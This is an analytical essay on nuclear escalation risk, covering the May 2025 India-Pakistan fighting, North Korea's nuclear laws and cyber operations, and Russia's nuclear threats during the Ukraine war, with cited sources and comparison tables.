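The Kargil war came within a year of the nuclear tests, but Pakistani officers had proposed similar operations before then, and Benazir Bhutto said she had turned one down as prime minister. The tests may still have emboldened Pakistan, the weaker side, by changing the officers' estimate of India's response. They seem to have expected that India would not dare to widen the war, and India did win without widening it.

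### May 2025

India has responded more forcefully over time to attacks it blames on Pakistan. South Asian Voices, an online magazine, lists a large mobilisation in 2001, raids across the Line of Control in 2016, and an air strike in undisputed Pakistani territory in 2019. The fighting in 2025 went much further. *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026), which draws on 30 interviews with experts and former officials and officers from both countries, calls it the most severe confrontation since the 1971 war. *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* (Kimball and Liang, 2025) calls it the worst since the Kargil war. The second description is safer because Kargil killed far more people, although the 2025 strikes reached deeper into both countries.

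The most careful chronology is the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), by the political scientist Christopher Clary. All times below are Indian.

**22 April to 6 May.** Gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, a tourist spot in Indian-administered Kashmir. The Resistance Front, an offshoot of the Pakistan-based group Lashkar-e-Taiba, claimed responsibility, then retracted the claim. India accused Pakistan of sponsoring the attack and suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, which divides the rivers both countries depend on and had stayed in force through every earlier crisis. Pakistan denied involvement, closed its airspace to Indian aircraft and said it would treat any diversion of water as an act of war.

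Shortly after midnight on 7 May, India launched Operation Sindoor, attacking nine sites that it described as terrorist camps. Five were in Pakistani-administered Kashmir and four in Punjab, Pakistan's heartland. India avoided military targets to show restraint. This left Pakistan's air defences intact, which may have helped Pakistani forces shoot down several Indian aircraft. Clary thinks the fighting could have ended there, with each side able to claim a success.

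**8 and 9 May.** According to India, Pakistan sent drones and missiles against 15 places on the first night. Indian drones then attacked Pakistani air-defence radars, including one at Lahore. India called this a response "in the same domain, with the same intensity". Pakistan publicly denied having attacked, so Pakistanis who believed their government saw the Indian response as fresh aggression. Both sides did much the same the next night. The American vice president, JD Vance, called the war "fundamentally none of our business". The next day he received intelligence that officials described to CNN as alarming. He then changed his approach and phoned the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, at about 9.30 that evening.

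The content of the intelligence is unclear. The New York Times linked American fears to the strikes on Pakistani air bases, but Vance called before the heaviest of those strikes. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the intelligence concerned the launch of an Indian BrahMos cruise missile. Clary suggests that the Americans may have seen a change in the readiness of Pakistan's nuclear forces, but has no direct evidence.

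Soon after midnight on 10 May, Indian air defences seem to have intercepted a Pakistani ballistic missile near Sirsa, about 130 kilometres from the border. Before dawn, India then hit at least 11 sites, while Pakistan launched larger drones and more missiles in an operation it called Bunyanum Marsoos. McClafferty describes the Indian targets as 11 air bases, but Clary's list includes three radar stations. Their times for India's strike on the Nur Khan base, near the capital, Islamabad, also differ by half an hour. It isn't certain who escalated first that night.

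Nur Khan was the most dangerous target India hit. BusinessWorld puts it just over a mile from the headquarters of Pakistan's nuclear planning staff. Retired Indian officers told McClafferty that India had not meant to attack nuclear facilities, though one said that hitting a target so close was "in a sense a message" that India could reach anywhere in Pakistan. Pakistani leaders could have taken the strike as the start of an attempt to cut them off from their nuclear weapons. Clary judges that India remained "several doors away" from nuclear use, but there is too little evidence to say whether Pakistan's leaders thought so.

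At about 8 a.m. on 10 May, Reuters reported, citing Pakistan's military, that Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, the body of civilian and military leaders that decides on the use of nuclear weapons. Within about three hours, Defence Minister Khawaja Asif said that no meeting was scheduled. If the announcement was meant as a signal, it was the most overt nuclear signal of the conflict. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke to Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, at around the same time, and Clary thinks the announcement might have prompted the call. The announcement came too late to explain Vance's alarm the evening before.

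On 10 May, Pakistan's director of military operations rang his Indian counterpart at 9.15 a.m. and got no answer. The two spoke briefly at 1.15 p.m. and at 3.30 p.m. agreed a ceasefire, to begin at 5 p.m. President Donald Trump announced it at 5.25 p.m., before either government did, and credited American mediation. India's announcement half an hour later did not mention the United States. Some accounts give the wrong date, including ISD's *Missiles and misinformation* (2025), which puts the ceasefire on 11 May.

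The governments disagree about most of the important facts:

| Disputed | India | Pakistan | Other evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who was behind Pahalgam | Pakistan | An Indian "false flag" | India published little proof, but most governments accepted its conclusion |
| Deaths in the first strikes | More than 100 terrorists | 40 civilians | Clary doubts that many militants were there, because Pakistan had ample warning |
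| Indian aircraft lost on 7 May | Some; no number given | Six | Wreckage and foreign officials support at least two, possibly four |
| Pakistani drone attacks before the last night | Hundreds | None | Videos and witnesses confirm that Indian air defences were firing |
| Damage to Indian bases on 10 May | Limited, at four places | Major, at 15 air bases | Satellite images show no clear major damage |
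| Who arranged the ceasefire | The two armies, after Pakistan asked | The United States helped | Clary credits the United States with a major role |

Satellite images do confirm Indian hits on most of the Pakistani bases, though not damage severe enough to disable them.

India says the two armies settled the ceasefire, while Trump says Americans arranged it. Both accounts seem to be true. Rubio seems to have obtained Munir's agreement and passed it to India's foreign minister, who insisted that Pakistan make the proposal through the military hotline. India has a strong reason to play down the American part, since it has long rejected outside mediation over Kashmir. It also denied Trump's claim that offers of trade had persuaded it to stop fighting.

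### Hacking and fake recordings

SIPRI's researchers noted that India and Pakistan openly used cyber operations alongside conventional force (Asianet Newsable), but little is publicly known about what the military operations achieved. The best-documented intrusions were crude: hackers took over the X accounts of Pakistan's economic affairs ministry and the Karachi Port Trust, and posted that Indian forces had attacked the port (The Truth International). Pakistani media claimed that a cyberattack had disabled 70 per cent of India's power grid, but the Indian government said this was false.

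The hacked post about Karachi was dangerous because it was plausible. India's navy later said it had prepared to strike the city but did not, according to South Asian Voices. An Indian journalist close to the government also reported that, in a call on the morning of 10 May, Pakistan's military said it feared an imminent attack on the port. There is no evidence that the fake post caused that fear, but a commander who already expected an attack would have found the post easy to believe.

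AI-made fakes added to the confusion. In one video with nearly perfect lip movements, Pakistan's army spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, appeared to admit the loss of two fighter jets (RNZ (2025)). Others showed Modi apologising to Pakistan, or Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif conceding defeat. Some of the most damaging falsehoods did not need AI. Indian television channels falsely reported an attack on Karachi and the fall of Islamabad, and social media users spread a rumour that India had bombed a nuclear storage site in Pakistan's Kirana Hills. The Indian Air Force denied the strike, and at least one video offered as proof came from another conflict.

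The most alarming claim is that people shared a fake recording of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert. The earliest version appears to be in Modern Diplomacy's *How AI-Powered Disinformation Could Ignite a Nuclear Crisis in South Asia* (2025), by Adan Mirza, a doctoral student in Islamabad. Nazir and Imtiaz repeat it in similar words in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*. Neither piece cites a copy of the recording, a news report or a fact-check. McClafferty's examples of the prominent fakes are apologies and admissions of defeat, not nuclear alerts. The recording may have existed, since many fakes vanish quickly, but the claim is unverified and does not establish a near miss. Fact-checkers did examine one nuclear-themed fake, a video in which Trump appears to warn India about nuclear escalation. It refers to a violation of the ceasefire, so it came after the fighting (Full Fact's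 *Video of Donald Trump talking about India and Pakistan is a deepfake*).

Wan (2026) argues in *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a SIPRI paper, that AI-made disinformation could easily have turned the crisis into a longer conflict, with nuclear confrontation possible. India's chief of defence staff said that countering fake news took up 15 per cent of the forces' time. But no public evidence shows that a leader on either side acted on a fake. Pakistan's ordinary, official denial of its own drone attacks probably did more to mislead people about who was escalating than the fakes did.

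### What each side learned

Two days after the ceasefire, Modi announced that India would no longer tolerate "nuclear blackmail" and would strike terrorist bases wherever they were. Rajnath Singh said much the same in September 2026, Moneycontrol reported. Many Indian analysts conclude that Pakistan's nuclear threats no longer deter conventional strikes. Pakistani officials say their counterstrikes reinforced deterrence and India stopped because it failed to control the escalation.

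India has correctly concluded that it can carry out limited strikes despite Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan built full-spectrum deterrence to deny India any room for conventional war, but India still struck air bases near Pakistan's capital with missiles. Each Indian operation since 2016 has gone further than the last, so this was not a single lapse in deterrence.

But India also stayed well short of Kidwai's conditions. It did not send ground forces across the international border, there is no evidence that its pilots entered Pakistani airspace, and it accepted a ceasefire when it seemed to have the advantage. Newswav's *India, Pakistan developing new nuclear weapon delivery systems* quotes SIPRI's judgement that both sides deliberately kept the conflict conventional. Fear of nuclear war is a good explanation for this restraint, though not the only one. India wanted to punish Pakistan,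 not conquer it, and a ground war would have brought heavy losses even against a neighbour with no nuclear weapons.

It is harder to show that Pakistan's threats ended the fighting. One retired Indian officer told McClafferty they had been confident that the Nur Khan strike would not lead to nuclear war, because nuclear weapons would hurt both sides equally. The nuclear danger seems to have affected the Americans most clearly, since they went from indifference to urgent diplomacy in a day. This is close to Narang's catalytic posture, which Pakistan supposedly gave up in 1998 and which depends on officials in Washington being willing to intervene.

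The risk is that both governments believe they controlled the escalation in the 2025 crisis. One of McClafferty's interviewees expects the next crisis to start at the level of escalation this one reached. The safe endings of the 2016, 2019 and 2025 crises are weaker evidence of control than they seem. If each crisis had carried a 5 per cent chance of nuclear war, there would still have been about an 86 per cent chance of all three ending safely. Accidents add to the risk of nuclear war. In 2022 India launched a BrahMos missile into Pakistan by mistake, and Pakistan did not retaliate. If the same thing had happened on the night of 9 May 2025, Pakistan would almost certainly have taken it for an attack.

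Both countries have since changed their forces. In August 2025 Pakistan announced an Army Rocket Force Command for conventional missiles, which suggests that its leaders don't want to rely on nuclear threats against the next round of Indian strikes. In November it amended its constitution to create a chief of defence forces, and Munir got the post. *Pakistan Nuclear Risks* (2026), an Indian news agency's summary of an article in Fair Observer, says this gave one officer control of the nuclear arsenal. That is probably an overstatement, since the prime minister still heads the National Command Authority. In July 2026 Sharif appointed General Aamer Raza as the first head of a new National Strategic Command, which oversees the nuclear weapons (The Express Tribune's *PM promotes Gen Aamer Raza to four-star rank* (2026)).

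India traditionally kept its warheads apart from its missiles, but it may now have 12 warheads deployed on missiles in peacetime, according to a SIPRI estimate reported in *Why Has India Deployed Nuclear Warheads On Missiles In Peacetime* (Qasid, 2026). Deployed warheads can be fired faster, which is useful for retaliation but would also make a first strike easier, so the change does little to reassure Pakistan about India's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

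India has not applied Modi's new policy automatically. In November 2025 a car explosion near the Red Fort in Delhi killed more than ten people. The government called it a terrorist attack, and investigators suspected links to a Pakistan-based group, but India did not strike Pakistan in the following weeks.

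## North Korea and the fear of regime change

Pakistan's leaders fear losing a war to India, while Kim Jong Un, North Korea's leader, has reason to fear that losing a war would kill him. Saddam Hussein of Iraq, Muammar Gaddafi of Libya and, in 2026, Ali Khamenei of Iran all died after the United States or its allies attacked their countries, and none of the three countries had nuclear weapons. If fear of overthrow makes leaders accept more risk of nuclear war, the effect should be easiest to see in North Korea.

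### From fear to early use

Regime threat is a leader's belief that losing a conflict would mean losing power or life. It makes conceding about as bad as war, which raises the leader's critical risk. This explains why the leader might refuse to back down, but a decision to fire first also depends on the weapons. Han (2026) estimates in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* that North Korea has roughly 60 to 100 nuclear weapons and can make 7 to 18 more each year. American and South Korean forces could try to destroy most of them at the start of a war.

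Suppose Kim thinks there is a probability q that such an attack is coming, and that it would destroy his weapons and kill him. If he waits, he survives with probability 1 − q. If he fires first, the shock might make the allies stop, and he survives with probability k. A leader who cared only about staying alive would fire first when

k > 1 − q

Firing first would invite devastating American retaliation, so the regime's chance of surviving if it did so (k) must be small. If k is 5 per cent, Kim should wait unless he is more than 95 per cent sure that an attack is coming. In an ordinary year, waiting is far safer. But if he became convinced during a crisis that an attack was coming, firing would seem the better choice to him, even if the warning was false. The model is crude, and nobody can estimate k or the probability of an attack (q) well, but it suggests that fear of overthrow could keep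 a leader cautious for decades and then make him extremely dangerous in a crisis.

If someone else could fire the weapons after Kim's death, he would have less reason to hurry and the allies would gain less by killing him.

### The 2022 law

North Korea's parliament passed a law on nuclear forces in September 2022. It replaced a 2013 law under which the country could use nuclear weapons to repel or retaliate against an attack by a hostile nuclear state. CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons* lists five conditions for use under the new law:

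- an attack with nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction has happened or is imminent;
- an attack of any kind on the leadership or the nuclear command has happened or is imminent;
- a lethal military attack on important strategic targets has happened or is imminent;
- nuclear use is unavoidable to stop a war from expanding and to seize the initiative;
- a catastrophic crisis threatens the existence of the state and the safety of the people.

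The word "imminent" means North Korea claims a right to strike before anyone has attacked it. Jun Bong-geun, a South Korean professor, argues in APLN's *Comparing North Korea's Nuclear Forces Policy Laws* that the last condition could even cover a crisis with domestic causes. The wording allows that reading, though it's hard to see what North Korea would target with a nuclear weapon during an uprising.

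Under a separate clause, if hostile forces endanger the command and control system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", following a plan decided in advance. Some newspapers have compared this to the Soviet "Dead Hand", a system meant to ensure retaliation after the leaders were dead. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment thought a human procedure more likely than an automated system. In *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through in new N.Korea nuclear law* (Smith, 2022), he suggested that a senior party official might confirm Kim's death and thereby authorise the launch.

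The clause should deter a *decapitation strike*, an attack meant to kill a country's leaders, but it also creates risk. Officers who lost contact with Pyongyang would have to decide whether the cause was an attack or a broken cable. The published clause does not limit an attack to bombs and missiles, so an intrusion into the command network might also count.

Experts disagree about how much North Korea's 2022 nuclear law changed. Davenport (2022), in *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, writes that the main principles of the country's nuclear strategy have stayed the same since 2013, while CSIS sees a remarkable departure that lowered the nuclear threshold. Both have a point, because North Korean officials had threatened pre-emptive nuclear strikes well before 2022, but the 2013 law had not authorised them.

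There is good evidence that fear of decapitation shaped the law. In his speech presenting it, Kim named South Korea's "Kill Chain", a plan to strike the North's missiles, and possibly its leaders, if a nuclear attack looks imminent. The journalist Bob Woodward reported that in 2017 the Trump administration reviewed plans for a decapitation strike. However, a government that wants nuclear weapons for coercion would also describe them as a defence against decapitation.

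Under Kill Chain, South Korea plans to strike if it sees the North preparing to launch. North Korea's 2022 law plans for a launch if the South appears to be preparing such a strike. This combination is dangerous because either side's precautions could look to the other like the start of an attack. Jun adds that the law requires weapons to be ready to fire under any conditions, a higher state of alert than most smaller nuclear powers keep.

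### The 2026 constitution

North Korea's parliament amended the constitution on 23 March 2026. South Korea's unification ministry released a copy in May, and a North Korean website posted the full text on 10 November, according to *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim's expanded powers* (Reddy, 2026). Article 89 gives command of the nuclear forces to the chairman of the State Affairs Commission, Kim's state office, and lets the chairman delegate authority to use nuclear weapons to the state's nuclear command organisation.

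Many press reports mixed up the constitution and the 2022 nuclear law. IBTimes UK's *North Korea Vows Immediate Nuclear Strike On Assassination Of Kim Jong Un*, for example, described a "dead hand" mechanism in the new constitution but quoted Article 3 of the law. The automatic-strike clause was more than three years old when parliament amended the constitution.

| Text | Main nuclear provisions |
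| --- | --- |
| Law of 2013 | Nuclear use to repel or retaliate against an attack by a hostile nuclear state |
| Law of September 2022 | Five conditions for use, including imminent attack (Article 6); automatic strike if an attack endangers the command (Article 3) |
| Constitutional amendment of September 2023 | Makes the policy of building up nuclear forces part of the constitution |
| Constitution as amended in March 2026 | Kim commands the nuclear forces and may delegate authority to use them (Article 89) |

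Analysts also disagree about whether Article 89 is new in substance. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) calls the article North Korea's first mention of delegating nuclear authority. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) argues that it probably just publicises existing wartime plans, because the 2022 law already implied that others could launch if Kim was under attack. The second reading seems more likely, since an automatic strike without Kim requires somebody else to have permission to carry it out.

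Delegating launch authority is awkward for a dictator. Mobile launchers that scatter to remote areas and lose touch with Pyongyang are useless unless their commanders can act alone. But an officer who can fire a nuclear weapon without Kim also has some power over him. The Institute for the Study of War considers it unclear whether Kim would delegate in practice. The word "may" leaves the choice to him, so he can advertise delegation without giving up control in peacetime.

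### "An open declaration of war"

Kim visited nuclear production sites on 25 November 2026. The state news agency KCNA quoted him as saying that North Korea would regard any attempt to deny its nuclear status as "an open declaration of war" (Reuters, *North Korea's Kim calls for wider deployment of tactical nuclear weapons*, The Jerusalem Post). He also called for tactical nuclear weapons in several domains and for different missions. A few days earlier, he had ignored an offer from President Trump to meet (PBS News, *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons*, 2026).

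The statement can't literally describe North Korea's nuclear threshold, because the American and South Korean governments answered the 2022 law by repeating that they wanted the North to disarm, and no war followed. It is better understood as nuclear signalling, partly for a foreign audience other than Washington. Kim was about to travel to China, and EconoTimes' *Kim Jong Un Reasserts Nuclear State Status Ahead of China Visit* (2026) summarises a 38 North analysis that describes the statement as a repeat of existing policy and a warning to Beijing.

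### Iran under attack

Andrei Lankov, a historian at Kookmin University in Seoul, links North Korea's constitutional changes to the American and Israeli attacks on Iran. "Iran was the wake-up call," he says in The News International's *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed*, because the attacks killed much of Iran's leadership almost at once. The timing makes this plausible, since Khamenei died on 28 February 2026 and North Korea's parliament met three weeks later. In a speech to the parliament, Kim accused the United States of "state terrorism and aggression", an apparent reference to the war, according to Michigan Public's *Kim vows to 'irreversibly' cement North Korea's nuclear status* (2026).

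But the attacks on Iran can't explain the automatic-strike clause, which dates from 2022, and Lankov allows that the policy may have existed before then. The delegation clause might be older than the war too. 38 North's *Consolidating Kim's Rule* (2026) notes that the published constitution combines three rounds of amendments made since September 2023, so its text doesn't show when parliament added each provision. The attacks probably strengthened a fear that Kim already had.

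Iran's behaviour is better evidence of how a state responds when its regime is threatened, because the danger to its leaders grew sharply within a year. Iran had no nuclear weapons, though by mid-2025 it had enriched some uranium close to the purity a bomb needs. On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites and killed several top commanders. Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles and about a thousand drones at Israel over the next twelve days. When the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, Iran responded much more carefully. It gave warning before firing 14 missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar, and nobody was hurt. A ceasefire began the next day.

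The attacks of 2026 killed Iran's supreme leader on the first day, and American and Israeli leaders openly encouraged Iranians to overthrow their government. This time Iran spread the war, firing missiles and drones at American bases and civilian sites across the Gulf states as well as at Israel. It also stopped most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil. Its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that some military units were cut off and acting on general instructions given in advance. Iran had in effect delegated authority in case its leaders were killed, so the government did not fully control whom its forces attacked.

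Iran's cyber operations did much less damage than its missiles. In June 2025 its hackers mainly sent phishing emails and leaked stolen data, although Israeli officials said they also tried to get into private security cameras to see where missiles had landed. In March 2026 a hacking group called Handala, which American officials link to Iran's intelligence ministry, erased data from devices at Stryker, an American medical-equipment company. Iran had little reason to hold back by then, so its hackers probably did as much damage as they could at short notice.

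The change in Iran's behavior between 2025 and 2026 fits the claim that leaders who fear overthrow accept more risk, but there are two other explanations. Iran's restraint in 2025 had not prevented a second attack, so its surviving leaders may have concluded that restraint didn't work. They also had less to lose from escalation once the United States was already bombing them. In the critical-risk formula, this reduces the additional loss from disaster rather than raising the loss from conceding. A state with nuclear weapons would be in a different position because it could still make the situation much worse for both its enemies and itself.

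### Sony, WannaCry and stolen cryptocurrency

North Korea has also taken risks with cyber operations outside war. In November 2014 hackers calling themselves the Guardians of Peace erased data from thousands of computers at Sony Pictures and published the company's emails and unreleased films. Sony was about to release *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to assassinate Kim, and North Korea's government had already called the film an act of war. The hackers later threatened violence against cinemas that showed the film. The FBI blamed North Korea, which denied involvement. President Barack Obama called the attack cyber-vandalism rather than an act of war, and the United States imposed sanctions in January 2015.

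The Sony attack risked a confrontation with a far stronger country over a film. Kim's officials may have cared a great deal about the film, since his authority depends on North Koreans regarding him as untouchable. But they could reasonably have guessed that no American president would start a war over an attack on a film studio.

WannaCry, in May 2017, was far less controlled. It was a *worm*, a program that copies itself between computers without anyone's help, and it used a Windows flaw that the US National Security Agency had discovered and a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked a month earlier. WannaCry encrypted each computer's files and demanded a ransom of $300 or more in bitcoin. Within days it reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and British hospitals had to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. The outbreak slowed when a British researcher, Marcus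 Hutchins, registered a web address that the program checked for before it ran, which caused new copies to shut themselves down.

The United States and Britain publicly attributed WannaCry to North Korea in December 2017. The attack had earned only about $140,000, and paying the ransom did not reliably recover victims' files. The worm spread indiscriminately, infecting Russia's interior ministry as well as universities and petrol stations in China, North Korea's most important trading partner. Some researchers suspect that the worm escaped before it was finished.

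If so, WannaCry is evidence of the risk that North Korea's hackers created, but not much evidence of the risk that its leaders accepted. Even so, during a year of long-range missile tests and American threats, North Korea damaged computers in at least three other nuclear-armed states, including those of a hospital system, apparently without deciding to. None of those governments treated it as an armed attack, but they might have responded more forcefully if the infected computers had belonged to a missile-warning centre.

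North Korean hackers have since become much better at stealing money. In February 2025 they took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, the largest such theft on record. They had tampered with the software that Bybit's staff used to approve transfers, so the staff authorised a payment that looked routine. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that North Korea stole about $2 billion in 2025, bringing its total to at least $6.75 billion. Investigators also blamed North Korea for thefts of nearly $300 million each from the platforms Drift and KelpDAO in April 2026, which would take the total above $7 billion. In 2024, UN experts cited one government's estimate that hacking paid for about 40 per cent of North Korea's programmes for weapons of mass destruction.

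The thefts are probably the clearest link between the regime's survival and its hacking, since they help pay for the weapons that Kim believes keep him safe. But they are weak evidence of his tolerance for nuclear risk. Governments respond to theft with sanctions, indictments and seizures, and North Korea is already under such heavy sanctions that more would do it little harm, so even a cautious leader might approve every one of these thefts.

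### Caution when it mattered

North Korea's leaders have often provoked their enemies and then stopped when war looked possible. In August 1976 North Korean soldiers killed two American officers supervising the trimming of a tree in the demilitarised zone. The United States sent a large force, supported by bombers overhead, to cut the tree down. North Korean troops did not interfere, and Kim Il Sung, the current leader's grandfather, sent a message of regret. In November 2010 North Korea shelled Yeonpyeong, a South Korean island, and killed four people. It threatened a stronger attack if the South held a live-fire drill there, but after the South held the drill in December, North Korea said it was not worth a response.

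The most serious recent crisis followed the same course. In August 2017, after President Trump threatened "fire and fury", North Korea published a plan to fire four missiles into the sea near Guam. Kim reviewed the plan and said he would watch what the Americans did. He never ordered the launch, and the next year he met Trump in Singapore.

Kim himself has given a reason for restraint. In a March 2026 speech, he said that nuclear weapons had deterred war and let the state concentrate on economic growth, according to The Standard's *Kim Jong Un says North Korea's nuclear status is irreversible, threatens South*. A month earlier, he told a party congress that there was no reason North Korea and the United States could not get along if Washington respected the North's status, DW reported. These statements suggest that he does not expect an imminent attack, although he may also have made them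 to gain recognition as a nuclear power.

The record is strong evidence that fear of overthrow does not make North Korea reckless in general. It is much weaker evidence about what Kim would do if an attack seemed certain, because American and South Korean forces have not tried to overthrow the regime since the Korean War. In the model above, q has probably never come near the level at which firing first would make sense.

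Han suspects North Korea's aims have also changed, from keeping the regime alive to coercing South Korea. Its forces now rehearse tactical nuclear strikes on South Korean airbases, ports and command posts, while its long-range missiles are meant to make Washington hesitate to intervene. A larger arsenal that is harder to destroy should make Kim less likely to panic, but it might also make him bolder in small confrontations. In September 2026 a landmine in the demilitarised zone wounded three South Korean soldiers. Investigators found the mine was made in North Korea, but North Korea denied responsibility, as Cole (2026) reports in *North Korea drops new constitution*.

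## Russia's nuclear threats during the war in Ukraine

North Korea has made most of its nuclear threats in peacetime, but Russia has made its threats during a large war that began when it invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, but three states that do, the United States, Britain and France, have supplied it with arms. Ukraine and its suppliers have since done many things that Russian officials warned them against, so this war provides more evidence about nuclear threats than any other recent conflict.

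### Counting the threats

Voice of America, the US state broadcaster, counted 135 Russian nuclear threats between the invasion and 17 December 2024, about one every eight days. *Reading Russia's Nuclear Threats* (Stulberg, 2026) also puts the total at well over a hundred. *Deter and Divide* (Williams, Hartigan and colleagues, 2023), a study by the think tank CSIS, finds such threats at every stage of the war.

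Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century*, argues that counts like these mislead because most of the 135 were frightening references to Russia's nuclear strength or symbolic acts that left its forces unchanged. Perkovich divides words into *allusions*, which invoke nuclear danger, and *expressed threats*, which declare that a state will use nuclear weapons unless it gets its way. Actions are either *gestures* or *preparations* for imminent use. By these standards, Perkovich finds one period between 2022 and 2024 that clearly deserved alarm, from late September to early October 2022.

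The objection is sound because a raw count gives a television rant the same weight as an alert order. The distinction also matters in practice, because officials who hear a threat every week and see nothing happen may miss a serious one.

### February 2022

Five days before the invasion, Putin oversaw a large exercise of Russia's nuclear forces. In the speech announcing the invasion, he warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences they had never seen in their history. On 27 February he ordered the country's deterrent forces into a "special mode of combat duty", a phrase that outside experts did not recognise as an alert level. The defence ministry then said that extra staff had started work at nuclear command posts. American officials saw no unusual movement of weapons and did not change the US alert level, though they postponed a missile test. The order was what Perkovich calls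 a gesture.

NATO did not send troops, and it refused Ukraine's request to close the airspace to Russian aircraft. In December 2021, before Putin made his threat, Biden had already ruled out sending American troops, so Russia's nuclear arsenal probably would have kept NATO out of the war even without the threat.

The threats did hurt Russia diplomatically. On 2 March 2022 the UN General Assembly condemned both the invasion and Russia's order to put its nuclear forces on alert, by 141 votes to 5. The reaction put Russia on the defensive, according to Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research. He writes in *The limits of nuclear threats* (Podvig, 2026) that Russian officials denied any plan to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine and began citing their doctrine as proof. At that time the doctrine allowed nuclear use against a conventional attack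 only when the existence of the state was in danger.

### Autumn 2022

In September 2022 Ukraine recaptured most of the Kharkiv region in the north-east. On 21 September Putin announced a partial mobilisation and promised to use every available weapon if Russia's territorial integrity was threatened, adding, "This is not a bluff." Nine days later he declared four Ukrainian regions part of Russia, including land his army did not hold, so by his account Ukrainian troops were now occupying Russian territory.

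About 30,000 Russian soldiers were stuck on the western bank of the Dnipro river, around the city of Kherson, with damaged bridges behind them. Bob Woodward reports in *War* (2024) that American intelligence put the chance of Russia using a tactical nuclear weapon at 50 per cent if Ukraine surrounded them. On 6 October 2022 Biden spoke publicly of "the prospect of Armageddon". The New York Times later reported that senior Russian officers had discussed when and how they might use such a weapon, and that Putin did not take part. William Burns, then director of the CIA, said in 2024 that the risk had been real.

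Western agencies said they had seen no sign of Russia moving warheads out of storage. A commentary in The Moscow Times (2022) pointed out that outsiders would probably miss the most important step, Putin's decision. But Russia would also have had to move warheads from central storage to missile units or air bases, which is easier to see.

Several governments tried to dissuade Russia from using nuclear weapons. In October the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, phoned his Russian counterpart, Sergei Shoigu. The blog post *We know you are contemplating the use of tactical nuclear weapons* reproduces an account of the call in which Austin warned that "there is no scale of nuclear weapons use that we could overlook" and said that any use would make the United States reconsider all the restraints it had observed in Ukraine. India's defence minister told Shoigu that neither side should resort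 to nuclear weapons, and Xi Jinping said publicly that countries should oppose their use and threats to use them. In November the G20 summit in Bali declared both "inadmissible".

By late October Putin had begun to soften his nuclear threats, saying that Russia had only hinted at nuclear weapons in reply to Western statements. On 9 November the Russian army announced its withdrawal from Kherson, and two days later Ukrainian troops entered the city, six weeks after Putin had declared it part of Russia.

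People take opposite lessons from Kherson. Putin gave up the capital of a region he had sworn to defend by all means, which suggests the threat was empty. But the army got its soldiers across the river in good order, so the disaster that most worried American intelligence never happened. It is also hard to say what kept Putin from using nuclear weapons, if he was considering it, because the American warnings, the pressure from China and India, and the orderly retreat all came within a few weeks of each other.

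### Belarus and the Karaganov debate

On 25 March 2023 Putin said that Russia would station tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus, its closest ally. He cited Britain's decision to send Ukraine tank shells containing depleted uranium, which are not nuclear weapons. Russia had already adapted ten Belarusian aircraft to carry nuclear weapons and supplied Iskander missiles, which can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. In June Putin said that the first nuclear warheads had arrived.

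Analysts have found construction at a Belarusian depot in satellite images, but nothing that proves warheads are there. The question is hard to settle because no agreement lets anyone check Russia's promise, dating from 1991, to keep its tactical warheads in central storage, according to an article in the military journal per Concordiam. If the announcement was true, Russia had placed nuclear weapons outside its borders for the first time since the 1990s. NATO saw no reason to change its own nuclear posture, and Western arms continued to reach Ukraine.

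Some Russians wanted Putin to go much further. In June 2023 Sergei Karaganov, a political scientist with long-standing Kremlin connections, published an essay calling nuclear use a difficult but necessary decision. He argued that the West had lost its fear of nuclear war and that only fear would make it back down. He wanted Russia to escalate quickly and, if the West still refused to back down, strike targets in several European countries. He thought the United States would not retaliate, because no American president would sacrifice Boston for the Polish city of Poznań.

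Other Russian experts criticized the essay within days. Alexei Arbatov, Konstantin Bogdanov and Dmitry Stefanovich, of a Moscow research institute, replied in the newspaper Kommersant that nobody could count on keeping a nuclear war limited. Ivan Timofeev, who directs a Russian foreign-policy council, doubted that the West would back down and warned that a strike would turn friendly countries against Russia. Western critics of limited nuclear war make much the same objections, and Cunningham and Fravel found much the same doubts among Chinese strategists.

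Putin mostly sided with Karaganov's critics. That October, television hosts and academics were calling for a nuclear explosion in Ukraine, in Europe or over Siberia, but The Japan Times (2023) described Putin as enjoying the role of cool-headed decision-maker while keeping the threat alive. He benefits from tolerating the hardliners because they frighten Western audiences and make him look moderate. When Karaganov raised nuclear weapons while moderating Putin's session at the St Petersburg economic forum in June 2024, Putin again said he saw no need to use them.

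Russia's debate about nuclear use was partly aimed at Russians. A participant in The Cipher Brief's *How Putin Uses Nuclear Coercion Against Ukraine and the West* notes that Karaganov wrote a later article for readers in Russia, in which he complained that their government was doing too little. The Levada Centre, an independent Russian pollster, found that the share of Russians who thought nuclear use in Ukraine could be justified rose from 29 per cent in April 2023 to 34 per cent in June 2024, when 52 per cent were opposed. By November 2024 the share was about 39 per cent. Russians may not tell pollsters what they really think in wartime, but the trend suggests that constant talk of nuclear war made nuclear use sound more acceptable.

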